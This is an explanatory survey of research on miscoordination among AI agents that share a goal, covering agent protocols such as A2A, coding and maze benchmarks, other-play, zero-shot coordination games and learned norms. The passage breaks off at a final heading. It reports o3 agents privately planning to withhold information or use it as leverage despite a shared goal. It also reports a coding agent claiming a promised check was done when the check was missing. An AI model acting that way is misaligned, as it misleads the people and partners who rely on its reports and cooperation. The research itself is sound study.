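# Proposed remedies for miscoordination among AI agents: protocols, conventions, learned norms and governance

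## What goes wrong between agents that share a goal, and what remedies were proposed?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually one that runs on a large language model, that takes actions toward a goal with little human supervision. It may edit a program, book a trip or steer a car. Agents from different developers increasingly have to work together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, in which agents that run on different companies' models write code together. Two such agents can have exactly the same goal and each be good at its job, yet still fail because their actions don't fit together. Researchers call this miscoordination.

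Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" only for common-interest settings, where all the agents rank the possible outcomes identically. Two members of a team that wins or loses together meet this condition, but two agents competing for a prize only one can win do not, because each ranks its own win first. Agents in a common-interest setting agree on the best joint result, and they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it.

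People rarely share exactly the same goal, since even teammates care who scores the winning point. Software agents can, because a developer can give two of them the same objective word for word. Some agents with slightly different goals are close enough to count. For example, two driverless cars on the same road may each gain a little by getting ahead, but both would lose far more in a crash.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination from conflict and collusion. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals only partly overlap fail to cooperate, as when fishers empty a lake they share. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing algorithms jointly keeping prices high.

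### Why a shared goal is not enough

Agents with identical preferences have no reason to lie, cheat or hold out for a better deal, so miscoordination between them must have causes other than motive. Hammond and colleagues attribute it to incompatible strategies, credit assignment problems and limited interactions.

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the simplest case of incompatible strategies. Suppose two cars each score 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. A car that keeps right scores perfectly with other cars that keep right, but scores 0 whenever it meets one that keeps left. Neither developer has made a mistake that testing its own car would reveal. The problem gets worse with more options, because if two developers each pick at random among *n* equally good conventions, their cars follow the same one with probability 1/*n*.

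Developers of programs for chess or two-player poker do not have this problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect a player in isolation. An equilibrium strategy gives no such guarantee when the players need each other.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small driving experiment on this point. They fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned US rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they move left. In each simulation, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in text, and each fine-tuned model chose a move, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed.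 Their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for base GPT-3.5 models without the extra training.

The 77.5% figure shows that opposed conventions cause failure, but not how often independently developed agents end up with them, because the experimenters trained the clash in. A cleaner control would pair two models that had both learned the US rules, which would separate the effect of the clash from any general effect of fine-tuning. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect real vehicles, which have complex sensors and continuous control. Still, within the set-up, a model could help to block the ambulance by correctly following its own country's rule.

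An agent that learns by trial and error has to work out which actions led to a good or bad result, a problem known as credit assignment. If its partner is learning at the same time, the agent may drop a sound habit because the partner made a mistake, or keep a bad one because the partner compensated for it. Joint training has to overcome this problem. Agents from different developers have usually had no joint training, so they must generalise from the partners they practised with to partners they have never seen.

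Two agents that meet only once or a few times cannot learn each other's habits from experience. They need to exchange information or rely on an outside signal that both can observe, such as a traffic light. If they must decide in a split second, or if sending messages would take too many resources, they have to coordinate at the first meeting using only what they already know, which is called zero-shot coordination.

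### Two research agendas

The older of the two main agendas dates from December 2020, before the present generation of language-model agents. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, name four capabilities that cooperation needs, and illustrate them with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding** means taking into account what others will do and why. Has the pedestrian looking at a phone noticed the car?
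- **Communication** includes the question of whether one brand of driving system can exchange enough information with another for their cars to travel in close convoy.
- **Commitment** means making promises that others can rely on. A driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car is sure to keep moving.
- **Institutions** are the rules and expectations around the agents, from informal habits to laws and congestion charges.

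Commitment has little bearing on miscoordination, because it mainly solves the problem of agents that would gain by breaking their word, and agents with identical preferences never would. Dafoe and colleagues briefly mention one use for it here: a large firm that commits itself to a technical standard can change what many others expect, and so draw them to the same standard.

Communication can help prevent miscoordination, as the game Stag Hunt shows. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, both get 1 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 0, and a lone stag hunter loses 1.2. Their interests are close but not identical, because only the lone stag hunter suffers when their choices differ. If *p* is the chance that the partner hunts stag, then hunting stag is worth *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds about 55%. Two hunters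 who are unsure of each other may therefore both choose hare. If the first hunter says "stag" and the second believes it, the second's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes stag the first hunter's best choice too.

Two agents that communicate must give their words the same meaning. Dafoe and colleagues stress that even agents with no conflict of interest need common ground, the background knowledge that both share and can use to interpret a message.

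Their paper sets problems for researchers and contains no protocol or rulebook that a developer could adopt. They acknowledge that founding a field of cooperative AI is a bet about where productive conversations lie.

Just over four years later, and with language models in mind, Hammond and colleagues propose remedies for miscoordination specifically. The first is communication, which in principle makes the problem almost trivial. One agent announces what it will do and the others follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In practice, the agents must notice that there is something to coordinate, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar task. They must also connect the same words to the same actions, which agents with different interfaces to the same tools can fail to do. For safety-critical work, Hammond and colleagues suggest agent protocols,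 which are published rules for how agents exchange messages.

Norms and conventions are recommended when agents cannot communicate or when communication is not enough. People might design them, or agents might develop them by adapting to one another.

The remaining remedy is for agents to model one another by predicting a partner's actions, beliefs and intentions. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. If so, this remedy would help those systems but do little for others. Agents must also act on their predictions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, describes language models that can formally predict what a partner will do but then fail to use the prediction.

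In a later chapter, Hammond and colleagues propose governance measures such as joint testing of different developers' agents and minimum standards for interoperability. These are meant to address multi-agent risks in general, including conflict and collusion.

They also group norms and conventions together, whereas Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the two. A convention is a pattern of expectations and behaviour that helps agents with a common interest to coordinate. It enforces itself. Once everyone drives on the right, for example, a driver who switches to the left only risks a crash. A norm applies where motives are mixed and somebody could gain by breaking the pattern, and the group upholds it with approval or sanctions. Members of a file-sharing network who refuse to serve those who never share are upholding a norm. The difference matters to developers because a convention only needs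 all agents to know and adopt it, while a norm also needs agents that notice violations and respond to them.

### Who built the agents, and can they talk in time?

Hammond and colleagues sort cases by principal, their word for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Who built the agents matters more for choosing a remedy. A programmer who uses agents from three companies on one project is a single principal, but those agents may never have trained together.

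When one developer builds all the agents, it can train them jointly, give them the same instructions and change both sides at once. Coordination should then be easier, but it does not always go well. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three driverless Waymo cars blocked a residential street on 6 December 2025. Two of them had touched during a multi-point turn on the dead-end road, and the third could not get through. In a statement carried by KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo described the touch as "minor contact at low speed". Waymo said that it was still looking into the incident, so it is at most an illustration, not a proven case of incompatible strategies.

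The evidence from software is firmer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, summarises a study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular frameworks for teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. They identified fourteen ways the teams failed. One was that agents made conflicting assumptions, even though they were parts of the same system.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, went further and removed nearly every obstacle to cooperation. They put ten copies of the same model into a 20-round game and told all of them to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent's tasks required information held mostly by other agents, and a public directory listed who held what. Agents lost nothing by asking for information or by sending it, since the sender kept its own copy. A simple scripted policy (ask for everything missing, send whatever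 others ask for, submit at once) completed about 204 tasks. Ten copies of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that, and ten copies of OpenAI's o3 reached 17%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request on the agents' behalf, o3 rose to 95% of the scripted score, so it was able to ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. The o3 agents were withholding information they could have shared at no loss to themselves. This result is harder to interpret because each agent also had its own revenue, which sending information did not affect. The agents had a common interest because the instructions said so, and some models may have treated the others as rivals anyway. Stating a shared goal in the prompt does not seem to guarantee that agents act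 on it.

When different developers build agents that can talk to each other, such as coding assistants that pass work to one another, no developer can retrain the other side's agents. The agents can still ask questions, state their plans and follow a protocol if both sides support one. Coordination then depends partly on how well one model understands another's messages. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) describes a game in which one isolated model instance sends a natural-language message and another has to interpret it. When the two instances were different models, success ranged from 53% to 83% on a set of 30 word pairs. Two instances of the same model score 100% on that set by construction, so the figures do not measure how much mixing models lowers success, but they do suggest that ways of signalling carry over only partly from one model to another.

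Coordination is hardest when agents from different developers cannot communicate in time. Two cars with an ambulance behind them may be unable to agree on which way to move before the ambulance has to brake, in which case a negotiation protocol would not help. In other settings, privacy or the resources needed to send messages may prevent communication. Agents in these situations depend on a convention they both already follow or on a good guess about their partner.

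### Will more capable agents solve the problem anyway?

Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to be solved without much special effort as AI systems improve in general, and in particular as they get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They still see some risk in the near term. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' own aims oppose the outcome that people want, and more capable agents might make the problems worse.

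Better models should help, because they should be quicker to notice an ambiguity, ask about it and understand the answer. But in the driving example, if left and right are equally good and nothing indicates which side a stranger keeps to, an agent cannot work it out, however intelligent it is. A capable agent could at least recognise that it does not know, and slow down. Experiments would have to show whether more capable models actually do this.

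Early results do not favour Hammond and colleagues' optimistic view. Across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, general capability barely predicted performance (a correlation of 0.16), and the weaker o3-mini reached 50% of the scripted score, about three times what o3 managed. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and all eight date from 2025, which is old for this field. Hayler and colleagues also tested newer models, in simple common-interest games, and found that neither greater capability nor more reasoning effort reliably improved coordination. The optimistic view therefore still needs testing, separately for agents that can talk and agents that cannot, because conversational skill is of little use when, for example, a car has two seconds to choose a lane.

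## Do shared protocols and open communication channels solve the problem?

In principle, agents with the same goal can avoid miscoordination if one announces its plan and the others follow. This assumes that two agents don't announce different plans at the same moment, that the speaker does what it announced, and that the listener takes the announcement into account. The agents also need common ground, and Dafoe and colleagues note that more complex messages need more of it. They compare scuba divers' hand signs, a small agreed set in which each sign has one precise meaning, with American Sign Language. ASL is as open-ended and ambiguous as any spoken language, so it suits far more situations but takes much longer to learn.

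Today's agent protocols combine the two approaches. They fix a small vocabulary for the mechanics of an exchange, as the divers' signs do, but the content is often in ordinary language.

### How one agent hands a task to another

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and version 1.0 of its specification dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how an exchange works. Suppose a planning agent needs a driving route from another company's agent, which it has never interacted with.

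1. The planner fetches the route agent's **agent card**, a file at a fixed path on the other company's web domain. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, how to authenticate, and the connections it accepts in order of preference. The planner takes the first connection that it also supports.
2. The planner sends a **message**, for example "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". Messages can also carry files, links or structured data.
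3. The route agent can answer a simple request directly. For longer work it opens a **task** with its own identifier, as *Life of a Task*, a page of the A2A documentation, explains.
4. The task moves through a set of **states**. It starts as submitted and then working. It can pause because the agent needs more input or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. (A ninth value, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder.) The planner can check the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or have updates sent to an address of its own.
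5. The result, here the finished route, comes back as an **artifact** attached to the task. If the exchange took several turns, the task also keeps them in its history, according to Google Cloud's *Task* reference page.

The planner never sees the route agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. Companies can therefore connect their agents without revealing how the agents work, but each agent's only information about its partner's intentions is what the partner puts in its messages.

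The Model Context Protocol (MCP), by contrast, connects an agent to tools and data. In this example, the route agent might use MCP to look up traffic conditions while it works on a task it received through A2A.

A2A is designed for delegation, where one agent asks and the other delivers. When two cars choose lanes, or two coding agents change the same file, neither works for the other. They could still state their plans in A2A messages, but a joint plan is not one of the protocol's four standard objects (card, message, task and artifact).

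### What the protocols leave open

KQML and FIPA-ACL, two agent communication languages with roots in the 1990s, were meant to standardize the meanings of messages as well as their formats. They used formally defined message types for queries, beliefs, intentions and commitments. But they depended on hand-built vocabularies that were brittle and hard to scale, and they never spread widely.

In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 18 protocols at three layers: whether messages arrive, whether both sides can parse them, and whether both sides understand the same thing. They found increasingly mature support for the first two layers but little for the third, which covers clarifying a request, agreeing on context and verifying that an action matches what the sender meant. In their example, a human travel agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" would ask whether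 the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. They argue that current protocols deliver and parse the instruction correctly but have no built-in way to ask that question.

A2A does let an agent ask for clarification. A booking agent that notices that "Springfield" is ambiguous can put the task into the "input required" state, ask which Springfield the caller means, and continue the same task once it has the answer. But the agent has to realise that it needs to ask. If it assumes Illinois, it will never enter that state, and it will report the task as completed.

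The "completed" state only means that the booking agent has finished. None of A2A's nine task states records that the caller has checked the result against its goal. Version 1.0 also rejects further messages to a finished task, so a caller that discovers a mistake has to start a new task. Yuan and colleagues are therefore right that A2A does little to verify meaning, although it lets agents ask questions.

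Developers fill this gap with prompts and custom code. That can work well inside one company, but between companies it risks bringing the original problem back, because each developer may handle ambiguity differently.

Marro and colleagues proposed Agora in 2024 to avoid having to choose between a rigid language and an open one. Its agents use natural language for rare requests. When a kind of request becomes frequent, they negotiate a written protocol for it, and their language models write code that handles such messages from then on. No committee has to foresee every situation. But the agents need some common ground to negotiate a protocol, and if they misunderstand each other while negotiating, they may build the misunderstanding into the code.

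### What happens when coding agents can talk freely?

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use an open channel. It contains 652 programming tasks created from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and must each add a different feature. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code, and even the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks.

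Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can send free-text messages at any time, and its partner receives them at the next step. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often, so the models could do much of the programming, and dividing it caused many of the failures. In a small follow-up on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

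The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on communication, but removing the message channel made no statistically significant difference to success. Four of the five models did have significantly fewer merge conflicts (edits that software cannot combine automatically) when they could send messages. Messages helped the agents agree on who would edit which lines, but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines but still failed because they had never discussed which parameter values to use.

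Pairs of agents that stated a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Planning may not have caused the whole difference, since pairs were not assigned to plan or not to plan, but the difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts by hand and sorted the causes into three groups:

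- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised a check at particular lines of the code and later reported it done, but the check was missing after the merge.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange the information at all, for example because one never answered a direct question.

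These percentages are rough, because each case counts for two percentage points. Still, about three-quarters of the failures happened even though an agent had announced its plan. The theoretical argument for communication rules out lying, but not an agent that wrongly believes it has finished or one that reads a message and then forgets to allow for it.

The partner could not check the claim about the missing code either, because it had no access to the other copy. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange details that can be checked, such as a function's exact signature (its name and inputs) or the exact place where new code will go. Developers could build this into a protocol.

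The 25% figure needs some caution. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 pairs as broken and reported 79.1% on the rest with a different system. If the broken pairs failed under all conditions, removing them would raise the original 25% to about 35%. The single-agent rate would rise in the same proportion, so the gap between one agent and two would remain.

### Do more capable models communicate better?

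Three studies give different answers, largely because they set the agents different problems.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents the same six-by-six maze, with a different half of the squares hidden from each. The agents had to agree on every move, and nobody told them how to describe the maze. Almost all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. Larger models and reasoning models generally did better, with exceptions such as Grok-3, which did worse than the smaller Grok-3-mini.

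In one conversation, two Grok-3 agents lacked common ground even though both were polite and cooperative. The first gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), it meant a different square from the one the first agent understood, but the first accepted the report even though its own map showed a clear path there.

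*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. It defines the "tax" as the score of one model with all the information, minus the score of two copies of that model that each have part of the information. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success, and the strongest lost the least. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path.

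Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of combining partial information, not from conversation. When Davidson and colleagues gave both half-maps to a single agent, about a third of their models did significantly worse than with one complete map. Sun and colleagues compare pairs of agents with a single agent that sees the whole puzzle, so the loss they measure includes any such difficulty.

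The conversations had four common faults. Agents stated facts that neither of them had, did not ask for information they lacked, did not combine their two views before deciding, and accepted answers without checking them. Adding an instruction against each fault recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. This change is easy to make, but both agents received the new instructions, and a developer can normally change only its own agent's.

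The ten-agent game of Yadav and colleagues, in which capability barely predicted performance, leaves much less to interpret because agents only have to ask for information and send it. Some models planned not to send it, judging by the private notes that agents wrote before acting. In 39.3% of o3's notes, the agent explicitly planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

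Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. Instructions that spelled out the scripted policy raised o3's output by 83%. A small bonus for each piece of information shared raised it by 191%, which suggests o3 was responding to its individual reward and not just to the group's stated goal. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half the scripted score.

The results for o3 help to explain why the studies disagree. In the maze, o3 began by setting out a coordinate system, its own map and the information it needed, which made it a strong partner. In the revenue game, it understood the task but withheld information. Greater capability seems to help a model communicate clearly, but it does not reliably make the model share information, at least when each agent also has its own score.

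Newer models still have trouble coordinating, even when they can communicate. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on simulated household tasks for two to four agents. Simple communication only partly closed the gap between agents that planned separately and a single planner that controlled all of them. Agents that belong to different companies will often have no central planner.

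### What happens when the models come from different developers?

Most of this evidence comes from copies of one model talking to each other. Only two of the four main studies paired models from different developers:

| Study | Joint task | Did more capable models do better? | Different developers' models paired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | Two features in the same code | Leading models still lost about half of their solo success | No |
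| Davidson and colleagues | A maze with half the map hidden from each agent | Usually | Yes, selected pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | Puzzles with the information split | Yes | Yes, two pairs |
| Yadav and colleagues | Exchange of information among ten agents | No clear relationship | No |

Davidson and colleagues found some signs that models work better with related models. Google's small Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did well with the stronger Gemini-2.5-flash but did not improve with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1. Flash-lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than in mixed pairs. These results fit Hammond and colleagues' suggestion that agents with a common base model may find it easier to reason about each other. But Claude Sonnet 4 did at least as well with Gemini-2.5-flash or GPT-4.1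 as any of the three did with a copy of itself.

Sun and colleagues paired a weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, with each of three strong ones. Two copies of the weak model scored 0.35 out of 1, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87. A pair with one of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. The weak model scored about the same when paired with DeepSeek-V4-Pro or with GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as the weak model. Pairing models from different developers did not visibly lower scores here, but three pairs are too few to rule out an effect.

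Even these mixed pairs were easier to coordinate than independently built products would be, because both models had the same rules and ran in the same set-up. Agents from two companies would usually differ in their instructions, tools and memories as well as their models.

Davidson and colleagues found one remedy that a developer might be able to use without the other side's help. They had o3 write the first message to a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. This single message settled what the coordinates meant and where the agents were, and it substantially improved the result. It could not have revealed the route, because o3 had seen only half of the map.

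Bringing in o3 later helped less, probably because the models tended to copy whatever style of communication was already in use, and o3 sometimes copied a weaker partner. When o3 and GPT-4.1-mini worked together throughout, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. In Sun and colleagues' results, however, GPT-5 and its weak partner scored slightly higher when the weak partner began. A developer could still tell its agent to define its terms in its first message, which takes little effort, but it cannot guarantee that its agent will speak first.

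## Can agreed conventions or learned norms coordinate agents that have never met?

A well-chosen first message doesn't help agents that must act before they can exchange one. Their developers would have to agree in advance on how the agents should act, but they cannot foresee every situation and set a convention for each. Researchers in zero-shot coordination therefore study whether developers could instead agree on a general rule for choosing strategies.

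*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several firms' self-driving cars, which face new traffic situations every day. The firms can agree beforehand only on the method each uses to train its own car.

### Other-play

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers. They score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise, so on average they score one time in ten. Now suppose a match on one of the levers scores only 0.9. An agent trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as partner, will settle on one of the other nine. It scores perfectly with its copy, but a separately trained agent has probably settled on a different lever, so the two can expect to score only 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out, and if both choose it they score 0.9 every time.

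Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, finds choices like this one. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, the ways of swapping labels that leave the game unchanged, such as renumbering the nine equal levers. The agent then trains with a copy of itself that sees randomly swapped labels. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), the score when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂, while other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ. A strategy that relies on the label "lever 4" does badly because the lever with that label keeps changing for the partner.

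Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 24.0 with the partner they had trained with and 2.5 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which treated the card colours as interchangeable, raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.3. The score rose to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Agents trained on that extra task without other-play scored 17.7.

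These agents shared the same training code and differed only in random seed and network design, unlike products from two different companies. The developer also has to list the symmetries, which is easy for card colours and much harder for a city street.

### When the rule leaves a tie

Two developers can both use other-play correctly and still produce incompatible agents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-round game in which two players each pull one of two levers. The players score 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled.

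In the first round the agents can only guess. If they match, they can match again in two ways: both can repeat their lever, or both can switch. Under other-play, the two strategies are equally good, each with an expected total of 0.5. But if one developer's agent learns to repeat and the other's learns to switch, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and the expected total drops to −0.5.

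The developers could agree on a tie-breaker. Treutlein and colleagues built one from a randomly generated function that assigns each strategy a number, and each developer picks the strategy with the highest number. They proved that this solves the formal problem but rejected it as a solution to the real one, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary prior agreements such as a shared random function.

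Some researchers suggest that developers should share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds. One such idea, a general preference for simple strategies, would favour repeating over switching. The researchers admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. They also describe another game in which none of the strategies that other-play rates best is a sensible one to agree on.

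### Cat and Dog

Treutlein and colleagues' suggestion is easier to try with language models, because they can take a high-level idea as plain text. Hayler and colleagues tried it in November 2026 with nine small games, each built around one coordination problem.

In Cat and Dog, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A wall separates them. Alice can remove it at a cost of 5, after which Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly for 10, so the pair scores a sure 5. She can also signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. A correct guess then scores 10 and a wrong one −10. (Alice can instead end the game for 1, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.)

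Let *p* be the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it. If he always guesses, the signal is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, which exceeds the 5 from removing the wall only when *p* is above 0.75. With no convention, "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally plausible, so *p* is 0.5, the signal is worth nothing, and Alice should remove the wall.

In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was inherently better. It signalled anyway, assuming that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural convention" was that a light means dog, and never considered declining to guess.

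Shared training data sometimes gives models the same idea of what is natural. In another of the games, programs written by different models nearly all paired the options in alphabetical order and scored 9.5 out of 10, when the safe choice would have given 8. In Cat and Dog, however, some models sorted the words while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which gives the opposite code. Programs for that game averaged 9.75 with the partner strategy written alongside them and −0.5 with programs from other models. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. A German description would reverse the order of the animals, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

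Hayler and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, even though each model played with a copy of itself. The rates ranged from 4% to 53%, and even 4% counts as high because the games are so simple that failures should be close to zero. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made its performance worse. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, how often it removed the wall fell from about 75% of the time to about 5%, apparently because it expected its copy to find the same signal natural.

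The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6% to 11% of trials, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 0% of trials with little reasoning and 74% with a lot. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy that the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking missed. More reasoning helps when a model uses it to question whether a convention exists, but it can also lead a model to conclude without good reason that one does.

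### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that independent developers would all put in their agents' prompts. Under this definition, an agent should avoid any strategy that relies on an arbitrary convention. To test for this, the agent checks whether an equivalent signal could replace the one in its strategy and whether the two players could swap roles. If either is possible, it should look for another strategy.

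This worked very well in Cat and Dog. Four models from different developers played in every combination, and with the text every pair scored 5 in every game, though each pair played only five games. Without the text, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. Worked examples of good coordination from other games did not have the same effect.

Across all nine games, with each model again playing its own copy, the text lowered the failure rate in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts make the remedy look better than it is, as a few of the results show:

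| Game | Model | Average score, without → with the text | Failure rate, without → with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 → 5.0 | 53% → 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.5 → 5.0 | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 → 50.0 | 4% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 → −15.9 | 14% → 30% |

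Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog. A pair can use the early rounds to establish what a signal means and then score 10 a round. With the text, both models played safe in every round and never formed a convention. This counts as an improvement in the failure rate, but it reduced their scores by up to half.

In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The text stopped the collapses, but the agents got stuck more often, each waiting for the other to go first. One of them has to go first, but any way of choosing which is arbitrary, and the text discourages arbitrary choices.

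Hayler and colleagues acknowledge the excess caution but prefer it to confident mistakes. That preference seems right for two cars at a junction, where a crash is far worse than a delay. It is less convincing for two coding agents that have a week of work ahead of them and so have plenty of time to settle on a convention.

The text is practical for deployed agents because a developer can add it to a prompt without retraining them. It can help even when only one agent has it, though how much depends on that agent's role. An Alice that removes the wall gets 5 with any partner that can recognise a cat, but a cautious Bob whose partner signals instead can only decline to guess and take 0.5. Getting the full benefit would require many developers to adopt the same text.

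### Norms that agents learn from each other

Agents that meet repeatedly could instead learn the local rules or follow rules designed for them. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for artificial agents. These are restrictions, such as traffic rules for robots, that a designer sets in advance so that agents can pursue their own plans without getting in each other's way. A social law works if one authority can impose it on everyone, while learned norms are meant for situations without such an authority.

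Simulated agents can learn conventions without explicitly reasoning about them. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster and Leibo (2020) trained groups of agents by trial and error alone. The agents established conventions and switched between them, even when coordination required them to go against their own preferred outcome.

But agents that learn together only need habits that work within their own group, so two groups that learn separately can end up with opposite habits, like the US and Indian rules for letting an ambulance pass. Hayler and colleagues found the same problem in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Programs written by language models averaged 96 when paired with their own partner strategy but only 25 when paired with programs from other models, which is half what they would have scored by playing safe throughout.

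An agent that joins another group has to work out which of the group's habits matter. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, which directly benefit somebody, from "silly rules", such as dress codes, which don't. In the paper's simulations, members stayed in a group only if they believed that enough others would punish violations, and silly rules gave them more chances to check. When following the rules was a small burden, groups with many silly rules were better at surviving a false alarm that enforcement had collapsed, and they broke up faster when it really had. When following them was a larger burden, the extra rules destroyed the group.

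Agents with identical goals have less need for rules enforced by punishment. But an agent that joins a group with such rules cannot safely ignore the ones that look pointless, because the group may exclude it for breaking them.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn rules of this kind by observation. A newcomer answered exam questions alongside two established agents, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". Otherwise it received only "No response." A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding a separate component that inferred the rule and edited the newcomer's answers helped considerably, though the improvement varied by rule and model.

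The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. If the rule required one symbol and a group member habitually used a different one, the newcomer often used both. Children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying puts them at a disadvantage. Wynn and colleagues made copying a disadvantage by imposing a 200-word limit and giving some group members wordy habits, such as opening every answer with a sonnet. The best model's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

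The experiment is deliberately hard because the rules are arbitrary and the group never explains its refusals. Independently developed agents could avoid most of this difficulty if the groups they joined wrote down their rules.

### Rules that outlast the agents that made them

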